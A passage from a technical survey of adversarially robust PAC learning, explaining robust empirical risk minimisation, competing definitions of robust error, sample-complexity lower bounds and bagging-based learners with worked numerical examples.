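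Suppose the two groups in the example are closer together, with inputs running from 0 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 1, and the adversary is the same. The cut-off at 0.5 still has an ordinary error of zero, but its robust error is now 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%. No classifier can do better. The adversary can move both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, for instance, and whatever the classifier answers there, it is wrong for one of them. The same is true of every pair of inputs with different labels that are 0.2 apart. The agnostic guarantee is then only a robust error of at most 11.1% plus ε, so a learner can meet the definition and still output a classifier that an adversary can often fool.

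### Robust empirical risk minimisation

Robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, is the robust version of ERM. It picks the classifier in H with the fewest robust training errors. For a sample (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), it minimises

(1/m) · (number of examples i for which h(z) ≠ yᵢ for at least one z in U(xᵢ))

over all h in H.

In the first threshold example, suppose the largest training input with label 0 is 0.38 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.61. ERM may return any cut-off between these two numbers, and the worst of them has a robust error of about 15%. RERM has to keep the cut-off at least 0.1 away from both inputs so that the adversary can't move either one across it. It therefore returns a cut-off between 0.48 and 0.51, with a robust error of at most 2.5%.

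Even with unlimited data, ERM can choose any threshold in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, where the robust error can be as high as 12.5%. RERM improves with more data. Its robust error is at most ε once the sample contains an input from the stretch of probability ε just below 0.4 and another from the stretch of probability ε just above 0.6. With m examples, the chance of missing at least one of these is at most 2(1 − ε)^m, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough for a confidence of 1 − δ. For a robust error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, that is 106 examples.

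Like Hanneke and Shaeiri, Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, treats RERM as the formal counterpart of adversarial training. Both methods fit the training data against the worst alteration in U(x). RERM keeps this aim of the min-max objective and drops three things that a practitioner has to choose:

- **The search method.** The inner search of adversarial training may miss the most harmful z. RERM uses the true worst case.
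- **The loss function.** Networks train on a smooth loss because gradient descent can't work with a count of errors. RERM counts errors directly.
- **The network.** H can be any class of classifiers, and RERM finds the best member exactly. Gradient descent on a large network has no such guarantee.

Replacing the loss with a count of errors is fairly harmless, because a low worst-case loss implies a low robust error. With two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, a network that answers wrongly assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the correct label, so its loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averages 0.05, the network can be wrong on some perturbation of at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of the inputs. This calculation requires the true worst-case loss, though. A search may find only a lower loss, so a low value from a search does not by itself guarantee a low robust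 error.

For linear classifiers, no search is necessary. Let the labels be 1 and −1, and let the classifier answer with the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the input values. The worst change, as in the one-step attack, shifts this sum by ρ times the total size of the weights. A training example is therefore robustly correct exactly when

y(w·x) > ρ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

In the earlier example with a hundred thousand inputs, the sum has to be on the correct side of zero by more than 70. Deep networks have no such simple formula, and checking every z in U(x) can take a lot of computation.

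Montasser describes adversarial training methods as heuristics that implement robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), and his 2026 theorems treat RERM as an oracle that the learner can call on any sample without access to its inner workings. This separates finding a robust classifier for given training data from using such classifiers to do well on new inputs. Such theorems apply to adversarial training only to the extent that it finds something close to the RERM solution, and measurements on real networks show gaps.

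### Why robust learning isn't ordinary learning on more data

Ordinary ERM can sometimes replace RERM if every altered input is added to the training set with the original label. Suppose each U(x) has k members, so the larger set has km inputs. If some classifier in H labels all of them correctly, any classifier that ERM returns on the larger set is also a valid output of RERM on the original set.

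But the larger set isn't a random sample, because a thousand versions of one patient's scan come from one independent draw. The PAC bounds therefore don't apply to them as they would to scans from a thousand patients. If no classifier in H fits every version of every scan, the two methods also count errors differently. When one version of a scan among a thousand is misclassified, RERM counts a full error, while ERM on the larger set counts only a thousandth of that scan's weight. Theorists also treat U(x) as infinite for the usual pixel-by-pixel changes.

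Montasser and colleagues note that robust learning can't, in general, be rewritten as ordinary supervised learning with a different class or loss. It is a case of Vapnik's broader framework of general learning, in which minimising the average loss on the training data can fail even when learning is possible. A finite VC dimension is enough for ERM to succeed in ordinary PAC learning, but in robust learning RERM can fail on some classes of VC dimension 1, however much data it has.

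### The three sets of assumptions

The table compares the three models.

| | PAC learning | SQ learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Random labelled examples | Averages over D, each with an error of up to τ | Random labelled examples, unaltered |
| Noise in the training labels | None in the realizable case; any kind in the agnostic case, but the learner only has to come close to the best classifier in H | Every efficient algorithm also works with random label noise | As in PAC learning, but with robust error as the measure |
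| Adversary at test time | None | None | Replaces x with any member of U(x) |
| Knowledge of the perturbations | Not applicable | Not applicable | The learner knows U |
| Computation | Polynomial time in Valiant's definition; no limit in much later work | Polynomial limits on the number of queries, on 1/τ and on the time to compute each query | No limit in the definition; some theorems count calls to RERM |
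| Form of the output | Any classifier; in the realizable case, a proper learner needs at most a logarithmic factor more data | Any classifier | Any classifier; for some classes, every proper learner fails |
| Meaning of a lower bound | With fewer examples, no learner succeeds for every D, however long it computes | With fewer queries, no algorithm that uses only approximate averages succeeds; other algorithms may | With fewer examples, no learner achieves low robust error for every D |

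Robust learning shares most of its assumptions with PAC learning. In both models, the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution D that produces the test inputs, and the guarantee holds for every D. The adversary in robust learning can't choose which test inputs are drawn, but it can alter an input, such as a patient's scan, after D has produced it.

A robust learner knows U, which is the only information it has that a PAC learner doesn't need. *Robust Online Learning* (2026), which studies inputs that an adversary presents one at a time, makes the same assumption by default. Montasser's thesis also covers a weaker assumption, that the learner can only call an attack procedure. In the strongest version of this procedure, the learner submits a classifier and an example, and the procedure either returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there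 is none.

For linear classifiers, how the learner can access U also determines whether RERM is efficient. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in the realizable case, RERM takes polynomial time if a fast procedure can take x and z and either confirm that z is in U(x) or find a hyperplane that separates z from U(x). The set U(x) need not be convex, because a linear classifier that gives the same answer on all of U(x) also gives it on every point between members of U(x). The learner can therefore replace U(x) with its convex hull without changing the problem.

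The same paper combines a test-time adversary with random label noise. At a noise rate of η, the learner's robust error, measured against noisy labels, must be at most η + ε. This error can't be below η, since even a perfectly robust classifier disagrees with that fraction of the noisy labels. Montasser, Goel and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers in this setting. It works for all the standard measures of how much an input is changed, such as the largest change to any pixel or the straight-line distance.

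A lower bound on the number of examples applies to every possible learner, but Montasser's 2026 lower bound on calls to RERM applies only to learners that have no other access to H. Like an SQ lower bound, it depends on restricting the learner's access, and a learner that can examine H directly might need fewer calls.

### Two changes that can be combined

SQ learning and robust learning change different parts of PAC learning. Reyzin describes the SQ model as a restriction on the PAC learner. It limits how the learner gets information but keeps the same test of success. Robust learning changes that test, while the learner gets information as it does in PAC learning. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) defines the models this way, replacing the error function for robust learning and the source of examples for SQ learning.

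It therefore makes sense to ask for an SQ algorithm that outputs a classifier with low robust error. Such an algorithm can measure the robust error of a classifier f with a single query. Let q(x, y) equal 1 if f gives a wrong answer anywhere in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The average of q is the robust error R(f), so the query returns R(f) to within τ.

In the first threshold example, the learner could ask for the robust error of the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, with a tolerance of 0.01. The reply for the cut-off 0.5 is at most 0.01, because that cut-off's true robust error is zero. The cut-off with the lowest reply therefore has a robust error of at most 0.02. For more complicated classifiers, the difficulty is computing q, which requires checking the whole set U(x) and may take longer than an efficient SQ algorithm is allowed.

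Kearns's result on label noise also applies to robust learning. His method uses noisy examples to recover the average that any query would have on clean examples, regardless of how the learner uses the replies. An efficient SQ algorithm for robust learning therefore also works when some training labels are randomly flipped, provided the noise rate is known and below 1/2.

A proof by Hopkins and colleagues shows how separate the two changes are. They wanted a general way to turn a learner for the realizable case into one for the agnostic case, ignoring computing time. For PAC learning, they take an unlabelled sample, label it in every way that a classifier in H could, and run the learner on each labelled version. They then keep the resulting classifier with the fewest errors on a second, labelled sample. One version has the labels that the best classifier in H would give, so the classifier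 learned from that version is likely to be almost as good as the best one.

For robust learning, the last step counts robust errors instead, and only this step uses U. The learner also has to run on every subset of the unlabelled sample. One of these subsets leaves out exactly the inputs x, if any, for which the best classifier in H changes its answer within U(x). A learner for the realizable case has no guarantee on a sample that contains such inputs.

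For SQ learning, the scoring stays the same, but there is no sample to relabel, so Hopkins and colleagues run the learner on every combination of replies the oracle might give, rounded according to the tolerance τ. With T queries, this takes about (1/τ)^T runs, or ten billion for ten queries with a tolerance of 0.1.

### Families of distribution pairs

The definitions so far fix a class of classifiers and allow any distribution, whereas *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) fixes a family of possible distributions and allows any classifier.

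In their definition, a learning task is a family of pairs (D₀, D₁). Inputs with label 0 come from D₀ and inputs with label 1 come from D₁. The learner knows the family but not which pair it faces, and it receives n independent inputs from each of the two distributions. A classifier f is robust for the pair if, for each label i,

P[f(x + z) ≠ i for at least one change z of size at most ρ] ≤ ε, for x drawn from Dᵢ.

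The family is robustly learnable with n examples if a single algorithm finds such a classifier with probability at least 2/3 for every pair in the family. The choice of 2/3 is arbitrary, because multiplying the number of examples by a factor proportional to log(1/δ) raises the probability to 1 − δ.

Because the limit applies to each label separately, it can be stricter than a limit on the overall robust error. In the first threshold example, the classifier with its cut-off at 0.45 has robust errors of 12.5% on D₀ and zero on D₁, which average to the earlier 6.25%. With a limit of 10%, it would fail this definition but pass the standard one. The difference is larger when one label is rare. If 1% of scans show an abnormality, a classifier that always answers 0 has an overall error of 1% but an error of 100% on D₁.

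Bubeck and colleagues call a family robustly feasible if every pair in it has some robust classifier, whatever its form. This condition plays the role of realizability. The definition also doesn't compare the learner with the best classifier in H.

PAC learning is again a special case, except for details of how the two labels are treated. In this case, ρ = 0 and the family contains, for each classifier in H, every pair (D₀, D₁) in which that classifier labels all inputs from D₀ as 0 and all inputs from D₁ as 1. This family is huge, and a smaller one can express knowledge about the data. For example, Bubeck and colleagues consider families in which the inputs with each label come, at least approximately, from a neural network that generates images.

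A positive result for a small family of distributions is weaker than a distribution-free one because it doesn't cover data from outside the family, whereas a hardness result for a small family is stronger because it holds even for a learner that knows which distributions are possible. Bubeck and colleagues used the definition to prove a hardness result of this kind. They constructed a family for which ordinary learning is easy and a modest sample contains enough information for robust learning, but no efficient SQ algorithm can find a robust classifier.

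## Which wrong answers count as failures of robustness?

The standard definition of robust error compares the classifier's answer on an altered input z with the label of the original input x. This works well if the alteration never changes the correct answer, as when an attacker adjusts a scan too slightly for a doctor to notice. But some small alterations do change it. For example, a few pen strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A classifier that then answers 8 is correct, but the standard definition still counts this as an error.

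### Two definitions

Suppose a function c, the target, gives the true label of every possible input, including inputs that never occur under D. The constant-in-the-ball robust error of a classifier f is the standard one, with c(x) in place of y:

P[f(z) ≠ c(x) for at least one z in U(x)].

The exact-in-the-ball robust error uses the true label of the altered input instead:

P[f(z) ≠ c(z) for at least one z in U(x)].

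U(x) is usually the "ball" of all inputs within some distance ρ of x. A classifier with zero constant-in-the-ball error gives every input in the ball the label of x, while one with zero exact-in-the-ball error agrees with c on every input in the ball.

A learner can check for a constant-in-the-ball error on a training example using only f, U(x) and the label it already has. The constant-in-the-ball definition also makes sense in the agnostic case, where there may be no target. To check for an exact-in-the-ball error, the learner needs the true labels of altered inputs that nobody has labelled. If the inputs are real numbers, it would have to compare f and c at infinitely many points.

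In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) point out that the two errors are equal if no allowed change alters the true label. Otherwise, either one can be larger. In the second threshold example, the inputs run from 0 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 1, the true cut-off is 0.5, and the adversary can move any input by 0.1. The table gives the robust error of two cut-offs.

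| Cut-off | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the true one) | 11.1% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The cut-off at 0.45 gives wrong answers between 0.45 and 0.5, and the adversary can move any input between 0.35 and 0.6 into that range. The exact-in-the-ball definition counts all of these inputs as errors. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the cut-offs at 0.45 and 0.5 are equally good, even though 0.5 is the true one.

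Parity functions are an extreme case because flipping any bit in the secret subset changes the true label. If the adversary may flip a single bit, the correct parity function has a constant-in-the-ball error of 1 under every distribution, while a classifier that always answers 0 has an error of only 1/2 when all inputs are equally likely. Gourdeau's *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that the same happens with monotone conjunctions, which answer 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. For a list of three bits and uniformly random inputs, the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball error of 1/2, and always answering 0 has an error of 1/8.

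Authors sometimes mix the definitions. In their introduction, Bubeck and colleagues state the goal of robust learning in terms of the true label of the altered input, but their formal definition uses the label of the original input. They also mention a stricter notion of an adversarial example, in which the alteration must not change the true label. Under that notion, an answer is an error only if it is wrong by both definitions.

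### Two bits that always agree

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) preferred the exact-in-the-ball definition because it counts an attack only if the classifier mislabels the perturbed input. They proved that, under this definition, almost no concept class is robustly learnable for every distribution.

Their simplest example uses dictators, functions that return one bit of the input and ignore the others. Suppose the target is either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are equal in every input drawn from D. Both dictators then fit any training sample perfectly. At test time, the adversary flips one of the two bits, so the dictators disagree on the resulting input, and the output of f is wrong for one of the two targets. The robust errors of f against the two targets therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2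 or more.

More data doesn't help, because the two bits agree in every example. The PAC problem is still easy, since either dictator function has zero ordinary error.

Gourdeau suggests in the thesis that it may be unfair to expect a learner to do well when the adversary produces an input that doesn't describe anything real. For example, if a medical record lists a patient's weight twice, a record with two different weights doesn't describe any patient, and it is unclear what the right answer would be.

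The general theorem doesn't depend on impossible inputs, however. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class trivial if, for each input length, it has at most two members, which differ on every input. A single example then identifies the target. They proved that no other class has a distribution-free robust learner that uses a polynomial number of examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

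Any non-trivial class has two members that agree on some input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, some flip must take us from an input where they agree to one where they don't. The proof uses a distribution that gives every input some probability, but almost always draws inputs whose relevant bits match those of the input where the two members agree. For example, suppose the target is one of two dictators, the first bit or the second, and each of these bits is independently 1 with probability 99.9%. With probability 82%, both bits are 1 in every one of 100 examples, so the learner can't tell which dictator is the target. But on any test input, a single flip is enough to make the dictators disagree. A much larger sample would identify the target in this example. For long inputs, though, the distribution can make informative examples so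 rare that a sample of polynomial size is unlikely to contain one.

### Why the positive theorems still hold

This result is compatible with the theorem of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, because their theorem uses a different definition of robustness, constant-in-the-ball.

Every dictator's output changes when the adversary flips the bit it depends on, so its constant-in-the-ball error is 1. The best robust error in the class is therefore 1, so the theorem's agnostic guarantee holds for dictators but is useless, because any classifier meets it.

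When realizability means that some classifier in H has a robust error of zero, the learner can safely give every member of U(x) the label of x. Gourdeau notes that the positive theorem relies on adding these labeled inputs to the training sample. In the exact-in-the-ball setting, realizability means only that the target belongs to the class. The target's label may change anywhere within U(x), so the learner has no labels for the altered inputs.

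### How many flips can a learner withstand?

The theorem on non-trivial classes uses distributions chosen to make robust learning hard. Gourdeau and colleagues also studied monotone conjunctions when the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. In that setting, a polynomial number of examples is enough for exact-in-the-ball robust learning if the number of bits ρ that the adversary may flip grows no faster than log n, but not if ρ grows faster.

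An example for the negative half uses two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common, and ρ = 10. A random input satisfies each conjunction with probability 2^−20, about one in a million. A sample of 363,000 examples therefore has an even chance of containing no input that satisfies either. In that case, all the labels are 0, and the learner can't tell which conjunction is the target.

But about 59% of random inputs have at least ten ones among the 20 bits of the second conjunction. The adversary can set the rest of those bits to 1, and the altered input then satisfies the second conjunction but almost never the first. If every label in the sample is 0, then whatever the learner outputs, its robust error is at least 29% for one of the two targets. In ordinary PAC learning, it could answer 0 every time and be wrong on about one input in a million.

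In the thesis, Gourdeau turned this argument into a lower bound that is exponential in the adversary's budget ρ. For any κ below 2 and large enough ρ, the learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples. With ρ = log₂ n this is n^κ, which is still polynomial in n.

The positive half uses the standard PAC algorithm for conjunctions, which starts with the conjunction of all n bits and removes every bit that is 0 in some example with label 1. If the target has only about log n bits, examples with label 1 are common enough for the algorithm to find the target exactly. If the target is longer, the algorithm may keep bits that don't belong, but the adversary can exploit them only by turning the test input into one that satisfies the target, and log n flips are rarely enough.

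This proof also works for all log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. The condition allows some dependence between bits but rules out two bits that always agree. In the journal version of the paper, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021) showed that parity functions are robustly learnable under these distributions however many bits the adversary may flip. Two different parity functions disagree on a substantial share of inputs (at least half, in the uniform case), so a proper PAC learner with a small enough ε has to output the target. Parity functions are thus among the easiest classes to learn robustly under the exact-in-the-ball definition, although they get the worst possible score under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

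### Asking about nearby inputs

In the dictator example, the learner fails because it lacks information. Random examples don't reveal the true labels of the inputs that the adversary can reach. A learner that could request the label of any input would not have this problem. But when researchers tried such requests with handwritten characters in the early 1990s, the algorithm often generated images that looked meaningless to the people labeling them. Later work therefore allowed only local queries, which request labels for inputs close to a training example.

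*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of local query. One kind, the local membership query, returns the true label of one nearby input. For conjunctions under the uniform distribution, such queries don't raise the limit of about log n flips, because the total number of examples and queries still has to grow exponentially with ρ, the number of flips allowed.

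A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier f and a training input x, and the oracle either confirms that f agrees with the target at every input within distance λ of x or returns one where they differ. Whether this helps depends on how λ compares with the adversary's budget ρ.

If the query radius λ is smaller than the adversary's budget ρ, distribution-free robust learning remains impossible for many classes, including conjunctions and linear classifiers. Suppose the adversary can flip three bits, but the learner can query only strings within two flips of a training example. Let D always produce the all-zero string, and let the target be either "the first three bits are 1" or "the first four bits are 1". Both rules equal 0 on every string within two flips of the all-zero string, so no query can distinguish them, but they disagree on 1110…0, which the adversary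 can reach with three flips.

If λ equals ρ, the learner can carry out robust ERM. It revises its classifier until the oracle finds no disagreement around any training example. For a finite class H, a sample of

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples is then enough for every distribution. For conjunctions on 50 bits, with negated bits allowed, |H| is about 3^50. An error of 5% and a confidence of 99% then take about 1,190 examples. The algorithm is also fast. It starts with all 100 possible conditions ("bit 7 is 1", "bit 7 is 0" and so on), and every counterexample removes at least one, so it needs at most about 1,290 queries.

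With real-valued inputs, the number of queries may have no limit. For a threshold on a line, the oracle can keep returning counterexamples closer and closer to the true threshold. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore considered an adversary with limited precision, who can use an altered input only if the classifier is also wrong on everything within a small distance of it. For thresholds between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.001, the best learner then makes at most eight mistakes.

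The oracle is hard to implement in practice because it needs the true label of every point in the ball. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating it with an attacker that searches for inputs the classifier gets wrong, which they regard as a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training usually keeps the original label, so it would train a classifier to label the altered 3 as a 3 even after it had become an 8.

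### When every input is close to an error

Diochnos and colleagues proved exact-in-the-ball lower bounds for a wide range of problems, such as linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs and conjunctions with uniformly random bits. For n-bit inputs, if the adversary may flip b bits, and b grows more slowly than n, the learner needs at least

2^(C·b²/n)

examples, where C is a positive constant. When b is somewhat larger than √n, this already exceeds every polynomial in n. A learner that has to withstand every budget growing more slowly than n needs exponentially many examples. These bounds hold even if a robust error of 90% would count as success.

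A learner with m examples can't distinguish two targets that differ on only one input in 100m, because its sample will probably contain none of the inputs on which they differ. Its ordinary error is therefore at least of the order of 1/m for one of the two targets. The proof then uses concentration of measure, a geometric property of high-dimensional spaces which implies that almost every input is fairly close to any set of non-negligible probability. For example, if a classifier errs on one in a million uniformly random 10,000-bit strings, a standard inequality shows that the adversary can reach an error from 99% of strings by flipping at most 415 bits, about 4% of them.

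A learner must make errors extremely rare to keep them out of the adversary's reach, and this takes a very large amount of data. Gourdeau's threshold for conjunctions is sharper, since polynomially many samples are not enough when the adversary's budget is only slightly larger than log n, but the concentration argument covers many more classes and distributions.

Diochnos and colleagues also considered an adversary who can delete a small share of the training examples, which may be as small as 1/n^10, before attacking the test inputs. The adversary deletes the examples on which two very similar targets differ, so the learner can't tell the targets apart however large the sample is. With a test-time budget of √n, up to logarithmic factors, robust learning becomes impossible for the problems covered by their theorem.

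It is unclear how much of this carries over to photographs or speech. The proofs apply only to provably concentrated distributions, and Diochnos and colleagues left open the question of sample size for practical distributions.

### Forgiving a few perturbations

Both definitions count an input as an error if even one allowed perturbation fools the classifier. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed to ignore a small share of the perturbations. They choose a probability distribution over U(x), such as the uniform one, and a tolerated fraction γ. The probabilistic robust error is

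P[the share of z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y is larger than γ],

where the outer probability is over random pairs (x, y) from D. Like the constant-in-the-ball definition, it uses the label of the original input.

In the first threshold example, the cut-off at 0.45 had a robust error of 6.25%. With γ = 5%, inputs between 0.35 and 0.36 no longer count as errors, because at most 5% of their perturbations cross the cut-off, and the error drops to 5%. With γ = 25%, it drops to zero.

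Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training gives up accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against a few rare perturbations. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they counted a picture as correctly classified if the classifier was right on 99% of the points in its ball. By that measure, their training method beat every alternative they tested by six percentage points. They also reported that probabilistically robust learning needs only as many examples as ordinary ERM, whereas worst-case robust learning can need arbitrarily many.

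That result on sample size doesn't hold for every class. For every γ below 1, *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner, including ERM, can learn in this sense. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls, with all points in a ball equally likely.

Raman and colleagues' construction starts with m inputs whose balls don't overlap, all with the correct label 1. In each ball, every classifier in the class wrongly answers 0 on the same region, which makes up exactly a fraction γ of the ball and so doesn't count as a failure. Each classifier also answers 0 on a tiny extra region in some of the balls, which pushes the share of wrong answers in those balls just above γ. The class has one classifier for every possible choice of balls, so its robust errors can form any pattern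 on the m inputs. Different classifiers use separate extra regions, so the class can't shatter two points and its VC dimension stays at 1. They proved that for every sample size there is a class of this kind on which any proper learner has, with probability at least 1/7, a probabilistic robust error above 1/8, although some classifier in the class has an error of zero.

The sharp cut-off at γ causes the trouble because a tiny region can turn a success into a full error. Raman and colleagues also showed that ERM works for every class of finite VC dimension if the penalty rises gradually with the share of misclassified perturbations. A tiny region then changes the penalty only slightly.

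### Images, malware and text

The choice between the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions hardly matters for photographs with very small pixel changes. Diochnos and colleagues note that people usually give the altered picture or recording the same label as the original. The constant-in-the-ball definition is then the practical choice, because the learner can check it with the labels it has. Gourdeau cautions that this depends on the data. Boats and dogs are far apart in CIFAR-10, but some of the handwritten ones in MNIST could pass for sevens. If the perturbation set is large enough, a low constant-in-the-ball error would require wrong answers on some altered digits.

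For malware, the better choice of definition depends on U. An attacker who disguises a malicious program wants it to keep working. If U(x) contains only edits that preserve what the program does, the true label can't change and the two definitions agree. But if U(x) contains every file that differs from x in a few bytes, some of those edits will disable the malicious code. The constant-in-the-ball definition would then count it as a failure when a detector correctly calls the broken program harmless.

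Text is closer to the parity example, because deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the adversary may change any one word, a classifier that judges whether a review is favourable should sometimes change its answer, and only the exact-in-the-ball definition treats that change as correct. But that definition requires labels for the edited reviews. One alternative is to restrict U(x) to replacements that preserve the meaning, such as close synonyms, and use the constant-in-the-ball definition. It is then hard to decide which replacements qualify.

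Probabilistic robustness suits changes that nobody chooses, such as camera noise or typing errors. It offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If 1% of the disguises for a malicious program fool the detector, an attacker who tries 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

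## How many training examples does robust learning need?

Under the standard, constant-in-the-ball definition, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples in the worst case than ordinary PAC learning. Two papers proved this in August and September 2026. Before then, the best known bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and theorists knew that the most obvious learner, RERM, fails on some very simple classes.

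### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues constructed such a class in 2019. A small version starts with 300 inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap, all with the correct label 1. Each classifier answers 1 on all 300 inputs, but for 100 of them it answers 0 on one perturbed version. The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs. No two classifiers answer 0 on the same perturbed input, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The class that Raman and colleagues built for probabilistic robustness has much the same structure and also has VC dimension 1.

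Now let D be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, where the learner doesn't know which 200. One classifier has all its weak spots near the other 100 inputs, so its robust error is zero. A learner with 100 examples has to find that classifier, or one close to it, after seeing at most half of the inputs that D can produce.

RERM returns a classifier with no weak spots near the training inputs, so all 100 are near unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs belong to D, and nothing in the sample shows which ones. On average, at least 50 weak spots are therefore near inputs that D can produce, which gives a robust error of at least 50/200, or 25%. No other proper learner can do better, because it must also output a classifier with 100 weak spots, and any that it places near training inputs are certain to add to the robust error.

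The same argument works for any sample size m if there are 3m inputs and D uses 2m of them. Montasser and colleagues showed that for every proper learner, some choice of D makes the robust error exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combined the classes for all values of m into a single class of VC dimension 1. For any one of these distributions, enough data would reveal all 2m inputs and solve the problem. But no sample size is enough for all of them, so no proper learner meets the definition of robust PAC learning.

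ERM succeeds in ordinary PAC learning because, when the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample brings every classifier's training error close to its true error. Here the class's ordinary errors are simple, but its robust errors can form a huge number of patterns on the 3m inputs. A classifier can therefore have zero robust training error and still be vulnerable on a large share of new inputs.

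This construction needs large perturbation sets. Even with m = 10, each of the 30 inputs needs about 10 million altered versions, one for every classifier that fails near it. If every U(x) has at most k members, RERM does work with a sample of order d·log(k)/ε, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser attributes this result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes can't avoid the factor log(k).

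### The learner of 2019

An improper learner can robustly learn this class by taking a majority vote of any three different members. At most one member errs on any given altered input, so the vote outputs 1 everywhere and has zero robust error. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can use a suitable vote to robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension under any perturbation map.

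Their learner runs RERM on every subset of the sample that has a certain size, proportional to d. It then lists all altered versions of the training inputs, treating two versions as one if all the RERM classifiers label them alike, which makes the list finite even if there are infinitely many versions. Finally, it uses boosting, which builds a vote in rounds. Each round gives more weight to the altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, then adds a classifier that does well on the reweighted list. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every altered version of every training input.

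To show that such a vote also works on new inputs, Montasser and colleagues used a compression argument. Suppose a classifier is robustly correct on all m training examples and can be reconstructed from only k of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is then at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

There are only m^k ways to pick k examples in order, so it is unlikely that any of them leads to a bad classifier that fits the other examples by chance. With k = 50, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is 4.7%.

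Boosting produces a vote with many members, so Montasser and colleagues thinned it out. A random selection of members still has a correct majority on every altered training input if its size is proportional to the dual VC dimension d*. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers that inputs can split in every possible way: for each division of the set into two groups, some input gets the label 1 from one group and 0 from the other. Since each voter depends on about d examples, k is of order d·d*, and the learner needs about

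d·d* / ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ.

For linear classifiers, d* is about as large as d, so this bound grows like d². But d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. When d = 10, d* can reach 2,047 and d·d* can reach 20,470, whereas ordinary PAC learning needs a number of examples proportional to d, which is 10 here. The learner was also too slow to be practical, since it makes on the order of m^d calls to RERM for m examples, or about 10^30 calls when m = 1,000 and d = 10.

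Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on d could become linear, and they suggested looking at bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same procedure on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The bound from Montasser and colleagues had the best known dependence on d until August 2026, when bagging turned out to be enough to make the dependence linear.

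### Why a vote of RERM classifiers works

Montasser's 2026 learner repeats a simple step. It picks a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. The output is the majority vote of all the resulting classifiers. In the realizable case, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is

O((d + log(1/δ)) / m).

The learner therefore needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples to reach a robust error of ε, the same as in ordinary PAC learning.

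The main idea is easiest to see with a weaker adversary that must choose a single replacement φ(x) for each input x before the training sample is drawn. Robust learning against this adversary is ordinary PAC learning, because each classifier f in H acts on x as f(φ(x)), and the class of these composed classifiers has VC dimension at most d. A RERM classifier is correct on φ(x) for every training input x, so PAC theory guarantees that it is usually correct on φ(x) for new inputs too.

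This guarantee doesn't apply to a single RERM classifier, because the adversary can choose z after seeing the classifier. In the example with 300 inputs, the adversary looks up the classifier's 100 weak spots.

A vote over the RERM classifiers from all possible samples is different. The best attack on it is the z in U(x) on which the largest share of those classifiers is wrong. This z depends on the distribution D and the sample size but not on any particular sample, so the weaker adversary could have chosen it in advance. Montasser used this to show that the probability of drawing an input with some z that fools at least a fraction θ of the RERM classifiers is at most

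c·d / (θ²m),

where c is a constant. A majority vote fails only if θ is at least 1/2, which happens for a fraction of inputs of order d/m. Almost every input may have some weak spot for a given RERM classifier, but few inputs have a spot where half of the classifiers fail together.

A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser replaced the fresh samples with resamples of it. When a learner draws m − 1 examples with replacement from a sample of m, each example is left out at least 37% of the time. The resamples that leave out an example can then replace fresh training data when the learner is tested on that example.

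### Counting leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same rate independently a month later, and their proof is simpler. They report that the main ideas came from their long exchange with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the kept examples. In the exact version, the learner runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote of the resulting predictors.

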